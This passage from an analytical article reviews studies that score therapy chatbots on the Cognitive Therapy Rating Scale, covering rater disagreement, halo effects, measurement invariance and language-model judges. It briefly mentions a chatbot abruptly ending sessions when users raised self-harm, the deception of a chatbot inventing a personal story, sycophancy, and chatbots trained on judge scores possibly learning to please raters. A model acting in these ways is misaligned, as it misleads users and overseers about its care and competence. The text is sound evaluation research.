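The psychiatrist won on most items. The published results are the percentages of raters who gave each therapist high marks.

| Raters who gave high marks for | Psychiatrist | ChatGPT-3.5 |
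|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 52% | 28% |
| Guided discovery | 24% | 12% |
| Understanding the patient's inner reality | 36% | 19% |
| Being highly effective | 29% | 9% |
| Being very skilful | 43% | 16% |

The raters also thought ChatGPT asked too few questions and often failed to follow up on the answers. They noticed some empathy but found it generic. Seven percent of raters thought the psychiatrist stuck too rigidly to the agenda and missed chances to address what the patient needed.

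ChatGPT also did worse on understanding. The percentages in that row are 36% and 19%, and Acevedo and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.004 for the difference. However, the study's abstract describes the two therapists as similar on this item, and the American Psychiatric Association's *New Research* (2025), a press release about the study, repeats this.

Percentages like these can't be converted into total scores, because a rater who gave the psychiatrist a 5 for the agenda and one who gave a 1 both count among the 48% who did not give a 6. So we can't tell whether either session reached 40, or compare ChatGPT's result with Herbener and colleagues' 38.1.

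#### Why more raters don't help

Even if a single rater's typical error is 7.1 points, averaging 75 raters should reduce the error in each transcript's score to about 0.8 points. We can therefore be confident that professionals like these would prefer this psychiatrist's transcript to this ChatGPT transcript.

The researchers wanted to know whether ChatGPT or the psychiatrist is the better CBT therapist, but they had only one session from each. Seventy-five raters can judge which of the two sessions was better. If the quality of each therapist's work varies from session to session, though, their ratings are weak evidence of who is the better therapist, and having another 75 people rate the same two sessions wouldn't help.

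We can use Herbener and colleagues' data to estimate how much a chatbot's scores vary between sessions. If we assume the raters were well calibrated and remove their errors, the standard deviation is still about 6 points. Two sessions by the same chatbot would then differ by more than 10 points nearly a quarter of the time. ChatGPT may therefore have scored lower than the psychiatrist because its session was worse than usual or the psychiatrist's was much better than usual.

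The study also used only one patient scenario and one psychiatrist, who can't represent human therapists in general. It would have been better to produce 75 pairs of sessions and give each rater a different pair. Each session's score would have been less precise, but the averages would have reflected the therapists' performance across many sessions instead of just one each.

Acevedo and colleagues call their work a pilot study and say their findings don't apply to all AI therapy. They conclude that this version of ChatGPT was not ready to be used alone. That is probably right, but their experiment is only weak evidence for it.

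### Two psychologists, opposite verdicts

*Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) had many more sessions and far fewer raters. It used 27 conversations from Cheeseburger Therapy, a website where laypeople with 15 to 20 hours of training in CBT techniques counsel others by text. The people who sought help had agreed to make their conversations public.

The researchers recreated each conversation with HELPERT, a detailed set of instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4. The team that trained the peer counsellors also wrote these instructions, based on the same manual. The researchers kept the messages from the person seeking help, with slight changes, and replaced the counsellor's messages with HELPERT's. They did this to avoid exposing distressed people to an untested chatbot.

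Two clinical psychologists who specialise in CBT and work in the same office then scored all 54 transcripts independently, without being told which were HELPERT's. The table shows their average scores for five items and the total.

| | Psychologist 1: peers | Psychologist 1: HELPERT | Psychologist 2: peers | Psychologist 2: HELPERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal Effectiveness | 4.22 | 3.15 | 2.70 | 4.11 |
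| Collaboration | 3.85 | 2.78 | 3.26 | 4.07 |
| Guided Discovery | 3.74 | 2.30 | 2.89 | 3.74 |
| Application of Cognitive-Behavioral Techniques | 3.78 | 3.15 | 2.26 | 3.63 |
| Homework | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.48 | 2.22 |
| Total | 42.1 | 33.9 | 28.8 | 42.1 |

On average, Psychologist 1 gave the peer counsellors' sessions a passing score and HELPERT's a failing one. Psychologist 2 did the reverse. Averaging the two psychologists' totals gives HELPERT 38.0 and the peer counsellors 35.4. Reported alone, those averages would suggest that the chatbot did modestly better, although each psychologist scored the two far apart.

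A difference in overall strictness can't explain this, because Psychologist 1 scored the peers 13 points higher than Psychologist 2 did and scored HELPERT 8 points lower.

The two psychologists disagreed about what good CBT looks like. The peer counsellors chatted, joked and talked about their own lives. Psychologist 1 thought this built trust and got people to open up. Psychologist 2 thought it was disorganised and unprofessional, and complained about a counsellor who took a break to feed a neighbour's dog. HELPERT's messages were about twice as long as the peers' and explained CBT concepts at length. Psychologist 1 called this lecturing, while Psychologist 2 saw a stronger application of CBT.

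Young and Beck's manual supports Psychologist 1's view about lecturing and, to some extent, Psychologist 2's view about getting off track, since the scale penalises both. The manual doesn't specify how to weigh one fault against the other over a whole session.

The scores also look like a halo effect. Psychologist 1 scored the peers higher on all eleven items, and Psychologist 2 scored HELPERT higher on all eleven. Yet in their comments, both thought the peers were considerably warmer and both noticed a lack of guided discovery in HELPERT's sessions. Psychologist 2 still gave HELPERT the higher scores for Interpersonal Effectiveness and Guided Discovery. The Interpersonal Effectiveness score is partly defensible because that item also covers professionalism. The Guided Discovery score is harder to explain unless Psychologist 2's general opinion of the sessions influenced the item scores.

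Iftikhar and colleagues report ICCs for the total score of 0.50 for the peers' sessions and 0.70 for HELPERT's, similar to the 0.61 for the Beck Community Initiative's consultants. Despite these respectable ICCs, the two psychologists reached opposite conclusions about which type of session was better. Iftikhar and colleagues calculated each ICC within one type of session, so it could not reflect this disagreement. HELPERT also abruptly ended some sessions when people mentioned problems like self-harm. Those sessions scored unusually low, and a few obviously bad sessions make it easier for raters to agree on a ranking.

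Apart from those refusals, HELPERT's sessions all scored between 30 and 50, while the peers' ranged from below 25 to above 55. HELPERT followed a fixed sequence of steps and never had to deal with the consequences of its own replies, which may explain why its scores didn't show the large variation that surprised Herbener's team.

The main weakness of the design is that the people in these conversations were answering a human counsellor, not HELPERT. If HELPERT asked a worse question than the counsellor had, the researchers could still use the original answer. They corrected HELPERT when it misunderstood someone, which a real user might not have bothered to do. They also withheld anything the person had revealed only because the counsellor asked, which was fair but left HELPERT with less to work with. The study shows how HELPERT responds to a conversation it did not shape, but not whether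 people would have opened up to it, argued with it or left.

### A chatbot that outscored licensed therapists

The most favourable result comes from Limbic, which makes mental health software. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) randomised 227 people to a live, unscripted session with a licensed CBT therapist, a general-purpose language model, or the same model combined with the company's "Limbic Layer", a system that adds clinical reasoning. Twenty-two expert clinicians scored the anonymised transcripts on the CTRS without knowing who or what had conducted each session.

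The models with the layer outscored both the plain models and the human therapists in every area the clinicians assessed, including guided discovery. They scored 43% higher on average than the plain models, and the improvement was the same whether the underlying model was GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3.

This design avoids several problems of the other studies. The humans and chatbots had similar clients and the same raters, so the comparison didn't need a benchmark from earlier research. The study also had many sessions and raters. If the result holds up, the weakness in CBT technique that Herbener and colleagues observed is specific to particular chatbots, and developers can fix it.

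These results call for caution, however, because Limbic tested its own product and its summary gives no absolute CTRS scores. An improvement of 43% could mean going from 28 to 40, which is barely a pass, or from 35 to 50, which would be excellent. The summary also doesn't give the size of the AI's lead over the human therapists on the CTRS. Limbic reports that 74.3% of its AI sessions scored higher than the top 10% of human sessions, but that was on "clinician wellbeing ratings", not the CTRS.

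The human therapists may also have been at a disadvantage. They probably had to type, since it would otherwise have been difficult to blind the raters, and most therapists are used to talking. The clients rated the chatbots and the human therapists about equally. Either the clinicians noticed skills that the clients couldn't, or the transcripts read better to experts than the sessions felt to clients.

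Rollwage and colleagues also analysed 19,674 conversations from 8,920 users of the company's app. Over about ten weeks, 52% of the users with the most exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. But the researchers did not assign users to different levels of exposure. The layer is most active in structured therapeutic sessions, so the people with high exposure were probably those who kept doing the exercises, and they might have recovered more often anyway. Some were also seeing human therapists in Britain's National Health Service. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether chatbot sessions with higher CTRS scores lead to better recovery.

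### How old were the chatbots?

Most of the models in these studies are out of date. GPT-3.5, which Acevedo and colleagues tested, dates from 2022. GPT-4, the model behind HELPERT, came out in March 2023, and Llama 3 in April 2024. All three are generations behind the models in use in late 2026. Developers regularly update Claude and Gemini, so any version in a study published in March 2026 is older than the current ones.

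Dolan does not name the model in Herbener and colleagues' study. Because it ran locally, it was presumably one that anyone can download, and such models are usually weaker than the best commercial ones. Its score of 38.1 is therefore a poor estimate of what the strongest chatbots could score now.

Newer chatbots have CTRS scores, but not always from human raters. In *CCD-CBT* (2026), which describes a system of several language models that conduct CBT together, a prompted language model gave the CTRS scores. Two licensed practitioners rated the conversations for helpfulness, empathy, logical coherence and guidance on a separate four-point scale. A paper can therefore report both human evaluation and CTRS scores even if no person used the CTRS. Huang and colleagues had an outside clinician score 20 sessions by hand, but on only nine of the scale's eleven items.

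A newer model is not necessarily a better CBT therapist. Guided Discovery was a weak point for ChatGPT-3.5, HELPERT and the chatbot in Herbener and colleagues' study, although language models improved greatly at most other tasks over the same period. A model that knows more and writes better can still tell patients what is wrong with their thinking rather than help them discover it themselves. Limbic's results suggest that building a chatbot specifically for therapy may help more with this than moving to a newer general-purpose model.

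## Do the items still measure the same thing when the therapist is a chatbot?

A human therapist and a chatbot that both score 4 on Guided Discovery have shown equal skill only if a 4 means the same thing for both. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. Every comparison between a chatbot's CTRS score and a human average depends on it, as does applying the cut-off of 40 to a chatbot, but no study seems to have tested whether it holds.

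We can picture an item score as

score = *a* + *b* × skill + error.

Here *b* is how many points raters add for each extra unit of skill, and *a* is the score they would give a therapist with no skill. An item is invariant if *a* and *b* are the same for human therapists and chatbots.

Suppose skill runs from 0 to 10, and raters give human therapists a score of 1 + 0.5 × skill on Interpersonal Effectiveness. A therapist with a skill of 6 gets a 4. If raters give every chatbot an extra point for polished prose, a chatbot needs a skill of only 4 to get the same score. We could still compare chatbots with one another, because they all get the extra point, but we couldn't compare them with people. A difference in the slope, *b*, would be a bigger problem. If raters gave chatbots only 0.25 points per unit of skill, a chatbot would have to improve by four units to gain a point, and a human therapist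 by only two.

The items also have to group together in the same way for chatbots as for human therapists. The groupings may differ even among human therapists, since Affrunti and Creed found different ones for sessions with adults and with children.

A difference in scores doesn't show that invariance has failed. The chatbot that held sessions with 65 students scored higher than human therapists on warmth and lower on technique. Those scores could mean that the chatbot really was warmer or that raters score written warmth too generously.

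### Which items carry over to text?

Dolan notes that the scale was designed for video or audio recordings, and that using transcripts may have made some of the chatbot's interpersonal skills harder to judge. The form's wording supports this, since Young and Beck mention tone of voice and eye contact under Interpersonal Effectiveness and include non-verbal responses in the description of a 6 on Understanding.

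The scale's form has a tick box for transcripts, so rating from text is not a misuse of the scale. In one respect, it suits chatbots better than spoken therapy, because the rater of a chat sees the same words the patient saw, while a transcript of a spoken session leaves out the tone of voice the patient heard.

Still, the tick box shows only that Young and Beck thought raters could work from a typed transcript of a human therapist. The table is a rough judgement, based on the form's wording, of how well each item suits a text-only chatbot.

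| Item | What could change its meaning | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | The chat may have no fixed length | Mostly |
| Feedback | A 6 includes non-verbal reactions | Mostly |
| Understanding | A 6 includes the therapist's tone | Partly |
| Interpersonal Effectiveness | Tone, eye contact and genuineness | Poorly |
| Collaboration | Simulated patients may agree too readily | Mostly |
| Pacing and Efficient Use of Time | Assumes an appointment of known length | Only in timed sessions |
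| Guided Discovery | Little | Well |
| Focusing on Key Cognitions or Behaviors | Simulated patients may volunteer their thoughts | Well with real patients |
| Strategy for Change | Little | Well |
| Application of Cognitive-Behavioral Techniques | Exercises have to work in writing | Mostly |
| Homework | Needs an earlier session | Well over several sessions |

Some of these problems come from typing and would affect a human therapist in a chat window just as much. Neither a human nor a chatbot can hear the anger in a patient's voice when the patient is typing. People do find substitutes for vocal and physical cues. In a later version of their study, Iftikhar and colleagues describe peer counsellors who typed things like "Oh wow" where they might have nodded, and a psychologist who thought this made users feel heard.

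Genuineness is harder to carry over, because it concerns the therapist and not the medium. Young and Beck want therapists to be sincere and straightforward, without seeming to play "the role of a therapist". Developers instruct many chatbots to play that role. One of the peer counsellors told a user under family and cultural pressure that the counsellor's own husband came from a culture where he was expected to provide. This is a kind thing for a person to share, but it would be a lie from a chatbot. One of the psychologists remarked that an AI could not refer to itself in this way without deceiving the user. A rater who judges only the words would give the counsellor and the chatbot the same score, but a rater who takes genuineness seriously would not. The form has no rule for this case, because raters did not need one in 1980.

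The psychologists' ratings suggest that the Interpersonal Effectiveness item may work differently for the two kinds of counsellor, though they don't test invariance. In the later version, which had three psychologists instead of two, the item's ICC was above 0.60 for the model's sessions but only 0.26 for the human ones. The model didn't chat or talk about itself as the human counsellors did, so the psychologists had less to disagree about. However, the human sessions' scores also varied little, which lowers an ICC, and the model's abrupt endings to a few sessions probably raised agreement.

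For pacing, raters judge how well the therapist uses a fixed amount of time. A chatbot user can stop replying at lunch and come back at midnight, and it isn't clear what efficient use of time would mean then. A timed session avoids this problem. Raters would also need a rule about long messages, since a chatbot can fill a screen in seconds. One psychologist in Iftikhar and colleagues' study complained that collaboration disappears when one side "has the mic" for so long.

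Guided Discovery and Focusing carry over best, because a rater can see in the transcript who came up with a new perspective and whether the therapist asked for the patient's thoughts or guessed them. But the ratings reflect the therapist's skill only if the patient has to be asked. In *CACTUS*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that language models playing patients tended to announce their own problems in textbook terms. One said of its own thinking, "It might be labeling", the CBT term for defining a person by a single trait or action. A real patient would more likely have told a rambling story about an event such as a party. With such a helpful patient, a chatbot can discuss the right thought without any skill in finding it. The simulated patients were also too willing to try whatever the therapist suggested, which makes collaboration look easy. Lee and colleagues tried to correct both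 faults by giving each patient a detailed history and making some of them resistant.

### Six items instead of eleven

Lee and colleagues used a language model to write more than 31,000 counselling conversations and trained a chatbot called CAMEL on them. They scored conversations on only six CTRS items: Understanding, Interpersonal Effectiveness, Collaboration, Guided Discovery, Focusing and Strategy. They gave a weak reason for dropping each of the other five.

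They dropped Feedback, Pacing and Homework as non-verbal or practical matters that don't apply to counselling by text. But a chatbot can ask "What did you find least helpful today?", rush a patient, or suggest a thought record and ask about it the following week.

They dropped the Agenda item because the chatbot receives an intake form before the session. An intake form records why someone came to therapy, but not which problem they want to work on today or what should come first. Human therapists often have intake forms too, and Young and Beck still expect them to set an agenda in every session.

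The reason for dropping Application is the strangest. Lee and colleagues write that GPT lacks the ability to apply CBT techniques, yet they built their dataset by having simulated counsellors choose from twelve such techniques, including behavioural experiments, and apply them. Even if a model really can't apply any, the item should be kept and scored 0, which the form already allows.

A better argument for a shorter scale is that a one-off session has no earlier homework to review. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations are much shorter than real sessions and never continue into a second one. A developer would learn nothing from marking every chatbot down for skipping that review. But a human therapist would have the same problem in a one-off session, and it goes away when the chatbot has several sessions with the same patient.

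In *DMT-CBT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that conducts six sessions with each simulated patient, chooses homework from a collection of 383 assignments and returns to it in later sessions. They test the homework recommendations separately, but they use the same six CTRS items as Lee and colleagues. The system's CTRS score therefore gives it no credit for homework, one of the main things it was built to do.

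*CCD-CBT* uses the same six items and calls them "core". It comes from the same research group as *DMT-CBT*, and both papers compare their systems with CAMEL, so their shared choice is weak evidence that these six items matter most. Using the same items as CAMEL may simply have made the comparison easier.

### Why the cut-off of 40 no longer applies

Six items scored from 0 to 6 add up to at most 36, so even a perfect session would miss the cut-off of 40. Lowering the cut-off in proportion, to 40 × 6/11, or about 21.8, assumes that the six items are as hard as the five that are missing.

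Lee and colleagues kept six of the scale's eleven items, and scores on those six aren't comparable with scores on the full scale. Affrunti and Creed's clinicians averaged 2.93 on the six items and 2.20 on the other five, which include the four on which they did worst. Scaling up their six-item scores to a total out of 66 gives 32.3, almost four points higher than the 28.6 they scored on all eleven items.

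Using the short version can also turn a fail into a pass. A therapist who scores 4 on each of its six items and 2 on each of the other five gets 34 on the full scale and fails. On the short version, the same therapist gets 24 and passes comfortably.

CAMEL's best version averaged 28.8 out of 36 in Lee and colleagues' tests, which looks like a total of about 53 out of 66. Depending on how it would have done on the five missing items, its real total could be anywhere from 29 to 59. (A language model gave these scores, so they may have other problems too.)

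The papers on later systems also describe the scale in confusing ways. *CCD-CBT* uses a range of 0 to 6 for selecting conversations but gives the range as 1 to 6 for testing chatbots, which leaves no score for something the therapist didn't do at all. Both *CCD-CBT* and Liu and colleagues cite the 2001 British revision as the source of their scale, although the British scale has no separate item for Understanding. The pass mark on the British scale is 36, which is also the maximum score on the six items.

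It would be simpler to follow Young and Beck's instruction on the form not to leave any item blank. Where an item can't apply, as with Homework in a one-off session, researchers can report the other ten separately and not compare their total with the competence cutoff of 40. Otherwise, researchers will keep reporting totals from six, nine and eleven items under the same name.

### What exactly gets the score?

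A human therapist's CTRS score describes one session by one person, while a chatbot's score describes one conversation shaped by the model version, its instructions, the patient and chance. Chance plays a part because the model calculates how likely each possible next word is, and the program usually picks at random among the likely ones. The same chatbot can therefore ask a patient a good question on one run and lecture the same patient on the next.

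A chatbot's score also depends on its instructions. GPT-3.5's Strategy score rose from 4.07 to 4.62 when Lee and colleagues had it plan its sessions around CBT techniques. The prompt in Iftikhar and colleagues' study came out of 109 practice sessions and 52 weekly meetings in which peer counsellors revised it, so the resulting scores reflect the counsellors' work as well as the model's ability.

CAMEL's scores show that we can learn little from a chatbot's name. The first two rows of the table cover versions trained on the same data but built on different models. The other two rows come from one research group, which tested CAMEL in two studies with the group's own simulated patients and language-model raters.

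| CAMEL as tested by | Interpersonal Effectiveness | Guided Discovery | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, with Llama 2 | 5.41 | 3.80 | 4.81 |
| Lee and colleagues, with Llama 3 | 5.97 | 4.40 | 5.11 |
| *CCD-CBT* | 4.52 | 4.50 | 4.16 |
| Liu and colleagues | 4.60 | 4.53 | 4.21 |

CAMEL's score on Interpersonal Effectiveness fell from almost perfect to between "good" and "very good". Stricter raters or different patients may explain some of the drop, but the scores don't separate these causes, so nobody can tell from the four rows how warm CAMEL is.

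A chatbot's performance can vary from session to session, as a human therapist's does, but a developer can also replace the chatbot's underlying model overnight and keep the name. Reports of a chatbot's score should therefore give the model version, the instructions, the patient and the number of runs, and the score should lapse when any major part of the system changes.

One advantage of testing a chatbot is that it can meet the same patient for the first time repeatedly, which a human therapist can't do. If researchers ran it five times with each of 20 simulated patients, the differences between runs with the same patient would show how much its scores vary by chance, after allowing for rater error. The differences between patients would show which patients the chatbot suits. Researchers would have to keep every run, not just the best ones.

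### Raters who know, and raters who guess

According to Dolan, the graduate students who rated the chatbot in the 65-student study knew it was an AI. This could have lowered the scores they gave if they distrusted machines, or raised them if they were impressed that a machine could conduct therapy at all.

Hiding the therapist's identity helps, but raters can often guess it. Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, showed 54 clinicians ten replies to invented messages from patients in an online CBT programme. Psychologists had written half of the replies and a language model the other half. The clinicians recognised 79% of the human replies and 63% of the model's. They often identified the human replies by their uneven or informal writing. But the psychologists had written in Danish, and the translators deliberately kept their mistakes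 and odd phrases, so the clues may be different in other studies. A whole session also contains far more clues than one reply.

In Acevedo and colleagues' study, some raters commented that the therapist sounded like an AI, even though nobody had mentioned AI. Comparing the scores of raters who guessed right with those of raters who didn't would not show whether raters were prejudiced against AI. A rater may guess "AI" because the session was generic and give it a low score for the same reason, in which case the score would reflect the quality of the session and not prejudice.

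Good prose may distort ratings more than the label does. Lamm and colleagues didn't use the CTRS, but their clinicians gave the model and the psychologists nearly the same ratings for overall quality (4.00 and 3.96 out of 5), and rated the model higher for empathy (4.31 versus 4.08). But in written comments, clinicians described the model's replies as generic, sometimes too empathetic and not challenging enough. Lamm and colleagues suggest that their one-question ratings were too coarse to capture these faults, and that clinicians with complaints may have been more likely to comment. Polished writing may also have raised all the ratings a little.

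This would be a halo effect, and it is especially misleading with chatbots. Human therapists who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so a rater who expects a good session from a confident, articulate therapist will often be right, but a chatbot is articulate even in its worst sessions. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, an evaluation of a chatbot that helps people become more active, repeats a warning from earlier reviews that fluent therapeutic language needn't reflect sound clinical judgement. But fluency doesn't always impress raters. The psychologists in Iftikhar and colleagues' study counted the model's long, well-formed explanations against it.

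### Whose scores should a chatbot's be compared with?

Most human CTRS scores come from recordings of spoken sessions with patients in treatment. The chatbot that treated the 65 students dealt with milder problems, but it had less time and no voice. Raters can try to allow for the patient's difficulty, as instructed on the form, but this means guessing how the therapist would have done with a different patient. We can't tell whether the milder problems made up for the shorter time and lack of voice.

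The best solution is to give human therapists and chatbots the same patients and the same medium, as Acevedo and colleagues did by having their psychiatrist type. This is fair to the chatbot, but most therapists trained to talk to people in a room, so matching them at typing doesn't show that it matches them at their usual work. A clinic choosing between a chatbot and a text-counselling service needs the typed comparison. If the alternative is ordinary appointments, the human therapists should speak, even though raters will then know which sessions are the chatbot's.

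### One standard or a new scale?

Some would hold chatbots to the same standard as human therapists because the items describe what a patient receives. If patients need homework to apply what they have learned, they need it just as much when a chatbot is treating them. A special scale for chatbots could easily excuse whatever they do badly, and the history of the six-item version shows that this is a real danger. The evaluation of the behavioural activation chatbot also supports using human standards. Its researchers applied a scale like those used for psychotherapists, which let them identify which parts of the treatment the chatbot delivered properly.

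Arthur Herbener, who led the study of the 65 students, told Dolan that assessing chatbots properly may require "entirely new assessment approaches". A scale written for human therapists doesn't cover faults typical of language models, such as agreeing with users too much. Herbener also asks whether warmth has the same effect when the patient knows it comes from a machine. If it doesn't, a 5 for Interpersonal Effectiveness could accurately describe the text but not its effect on the patient.

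Herbener's points are good reasons to add to the CTRS, but not to replace it. Most of the items describe behaviour that a rater can see in a chat. A scale used only for chatbots would also rule out comparisons with human scores, which are a large part of why researchers borrowed the CTRS. Researchers could score all eleven items for both human therapists and chatbots, agree on a rule for rating genuineness, report Interpersonal Effectiveness separately, and measure faults specific to chatbots on another form that doesn't count towards the 66 points.

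### How to test for invariance

To find out whether raters treat chatbots and people alike, researchers need sessions whose quality they know independently of the ratings, which they could create by planting faults. Suppose they take 40 typed sessions with similar patients, 20 by human therapists and 20 by various chatbots, and write a second version of each with one fault added. In some, the therapist guesses the patient's automatic thought instead of asking about it, and in others the therapist never mentions homework. The same fault should lower the scores of human therapists and chatbots by the same amount. If guessing lowers a human therapist's score on Focusing by two points but a chatbot's by only half a point, the item isn't invariant.

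The researchers would also randomly label each session as human or AI for the raters, regardless of who conducted it. This would separate the effect of what raters believe from the effect of the text. Cordos, in *Review Reports*, describes a trial that used a similar deception on the people receiving treatment. Some young adults with anxiety received online CBT from a human therapist but were told it came from an AI.

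Two versions and two labels give four ways to present each session. Twelve raters could each score all 40 sessions once, with three raters scoring each session in each of the four ways. That makes 480 ratings. At an hour per rating, each rater would work 40 hours, which is expensive but feasible.

Researchers could use another set of spoken sessions to test how text affects the scores, with some raters watching the video of each session and others reading its transcript. If the transcripts scored lower on Understanding, part of a chatbot's disadvantage on that item would come from raters reading the session rather than from the chatbot.

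Checking whether the eleven items group together in the same way for chatbots as for human therapists would take a much larger study, with hundreds of sessions from each and many different chatbots. A thousand sessions with one chatbot would show how its sessions vary, but not whether chatbots that are better at Guided Discovery also tend to be better at Homework, as is the case among human therapists.

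The answer will probably differ between items. If Focusing passed these tests and Interpersonal Effectiveness failed, researchers could fairly compare how well a chatbot and human therapists find the key thought, but not how warm they are.

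## Can a language model do the rating, and can its scores train a chatbot?

A language model can rank therapy sessions roughly as clinicians would, but its scores may be much higher or lower than theirs. Huang and colleagues used such scores to train a chatbot. Two clinicians, who didn't know which version was which, then rated the trained chatbot far higher than the original. It is hard to tell whether the chatbot got better at CBT or only at the kind of conversation that raters reward.

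The main reason to automate the rating is to save time and money. An expert needs about an hour to rate a full session. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to score a transcript in place of a human rater, takes seconds, and Huang and colleagues estimate that it costs about three cents per short conversation.

### Predicting a pass from a transcript

Researchers began automating the CTRS before chatbots could hold a therapy session. In *Automated quality assessment of cognitive behavioral therapy sessions*, Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues (2021) used speech recognition software to transcribe 1,118 recorded sessions from the Beck Community Initiative. They used 100 sessions to tune the software and the other 1,018, conducted by 383 therapists, for the experiment. Their model predicted only whether a session's total score was at least 40, which is easier than predicting the exact total.

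They used BERT, an early language model that represents the meaning of text as numbers instead of writing replies. A second network processed these numbers for everything the therapist said, in order, and estimated the eleven item scores. The program then added up the scores and compared the total with 40.

The best version had an F1 score of 72.6%. F1 combines the share of the model's passes that were correct with the share of real passes it found. The researchers calculated it separately for passes and fails, then averaged the two. About 76% of the sessions had failed, so a program that failed every session would be right about 76% of the time, but its F1 score would be only 43%, well below the model's.

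BERT may not have learned much about therapy, though. A far simpler program that counted certain words reached 67.7%, while BERT reached at most 65.5% from the words alone. BERT beat the simpler program only when the researchers also supplied facts about the session, such as the clinic, the type of patient and how long ago the therapist had attended the CBT workshop.

Such facts can predict a score without describing what happened in the session. Clinicians score higher after training, so a model can predict that a session from before the workshop failed. The human raters usually knew these facts too, and Flemotomos and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned the raters' biases. Transcription errors may also have lowered the model's performance. The software made about 46 errors per 100 words, many of them on fillers like "um". A chatbot's transcript has no such errors, but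 a model rating it also couldn't use a clinic or training date to predict the score.

### A judge without a human check

Large language models made automated rating much easier, because a researcher can put the scale into a prompt. Tahir (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Open-Weight Language Models to Deliver Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, trained three small models on 1,160 invented CBT sessions written by a much larger model. Each trained model and its ordinary counterpart then held 20 sessions with each of five simulated patients. Seven sessions were unusable, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored the other 593.

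Tahir changed the scale for each item from 0–6 to 1–10, so totals could run from 11 to 110. Because language models can be unreliable with numbers, Gemini chose a phrase for each item, from "Severely Deficient" to "Outstanding", and a program converted it to a number. The best model, a trained version of Llama 3.1, averaged 67.9, which is above the ordinary CTRS maximum of 66. Rescaled to 0–66, that average is about 38, though the new wording makes even that comparison doubtful.

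The trained models scored 11.3 points higher on average than the ordinary ones, equivalent to about 7.6 points on a 66-point range. Tahir had no human ratings to check these scores against, and warns that the changes to the scale affect its validity unpredictably.

Gemini also seems to have used only part of the range. The best model's highest total was 77, which is what a 7 on every item would give. That model's scores for Interpersonal Effectiveness averaged 6.93 with a standard deviation of 0.29, so nearly every session must have received a 7. Scores like these can't show which sessions were warmer. Tahir also read the transcripts and found that the trained models often explored patients' concerns only superficially.

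### How TherapyGym checked its judge

Huang and colleagues compared their judge with clinicians before using it for training. They had seven language models act as therapists, all with the same short instruction to be a professional CBT therapist and to be "colloquial and concise". OpenAI's o3-mini played the patients. Each conversation had ten messages, five from each side, which the researchers equate with 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy.

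Two CBT practitioners, both co-authors of the paper, studied training videos from the Beck Institute and then rated 116 conversations without knowing which model had produced them. The newest version of the paper reports 993 expert ratings, while Huang and colleagues reported 1,270 in a February 2026 version. Scoring all eleven items once in every conversation would produce 1,276 ratings, so some must be missing.

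Both practitioners rated the same 23 conversations, and only one of them rated each of the rest. To measure their agreement, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the raters' disagreement with what we would expect if someone shuffled their scores at random:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For Guided Discovery, alpha was 0.23, so the practitioners disagreed 77% as much as they would have if their scores had been shuffled. For Pacing, alpha was 0.72, so they disagreed 28% as much as they would have with shuffled scores.

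For the judge, they used Spearman's rank correlation. This ranks the conversations from worst to best by each rater's scores and measures how well the two orders match, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Like an ordinary correlation, it isn't affected by consistent differences in strictness, so a judge that scored every conversation three points too high could still get a 1.

| Item | Clinicians with each other (alpha) | Clinicians with each other (rank correlation) | Judge with clinicians (rank correlation) |
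|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Feedback | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Understanding | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Interpersonal Effectiveness | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Collaboration | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Pacing and Efficient Use of Time | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Guided Discovery | 0.23 | 0.54 | Not reported |
| Focusing on Key Cognitions or Behaviors | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Strategy for Change | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
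| Application of Cognitive-Behavioral Techniques | 0.35 | 0.35 | Not reported |
| Homework | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of three candidate judges. When its prompt contained the scale's descriptions and short examples of each skill, its scores had an average correlation of 0.56 with the clinicians' scores. Without the examples, the average was 0.51. When Huang and colleagues gave the model complete conversations with clinicians' scores instead of short examples, the average fell to 0.24, possibly because the prompt became too long.

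The paper describes 0.56 as the average for eleven items, but it is the average of the nine listed in the results. The paper doesn't show how well the judge matched the clinicians on the other two, Guided Discovery and Application.

Huang and colleagues compare the 0.56 with the reliability of 0.59 that Vallis, Shaw and Dobson found among human raters in 1986. But the 0.59 is an intraclass correlation for total scores, so it measures something different. A fairer comparison is with the rank correlations between the two practitioners on the same nine items, which average 0.61. By this standard, the judge agreed with a clinician almost as well as another clinician did.

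But 23 conversations are too few to say precisely how well the practitioners agreed. The 95% confidence interval for alpha is about −0.22 to 0.68 on Guided Discovery and about 0.49 to 0.91 on Pacing. These intervals overlap, so pacing may not be easier to rate. Other evidence is mixed. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026), experts who rated chatbots' use of CBT principles agreed best on Socratic questioning, which is closely related to guided discovery. But alpha for Socratic questioning was at most 0.43, and the experts' agreement about which principles they preferred was close to chance.

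### The same order, but different scores

A judge can rank replies well and still be much too generous. *Mind Companion* (2026) describes a chatbot for acceptance and commitment therapy, a relative of CBT. Eleven people rated ten pairs of replies, and a language model rated the same ones. The rank correlation was 0.86 for Understanding and for Collaboration. Yet the model gave GPT-5.2's replies an average overall score of 6.65, close to the maximum, while the people gave them 5.30. (The researchers call these people experts, but two had no prior knowledge of the therapy.)

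A high rank correlation therefore doesn't justify applying the cut-off of 40 to a judge's scores. Someone first has to check that the judge gives a 4 for about the same level of skill as a clinician does.

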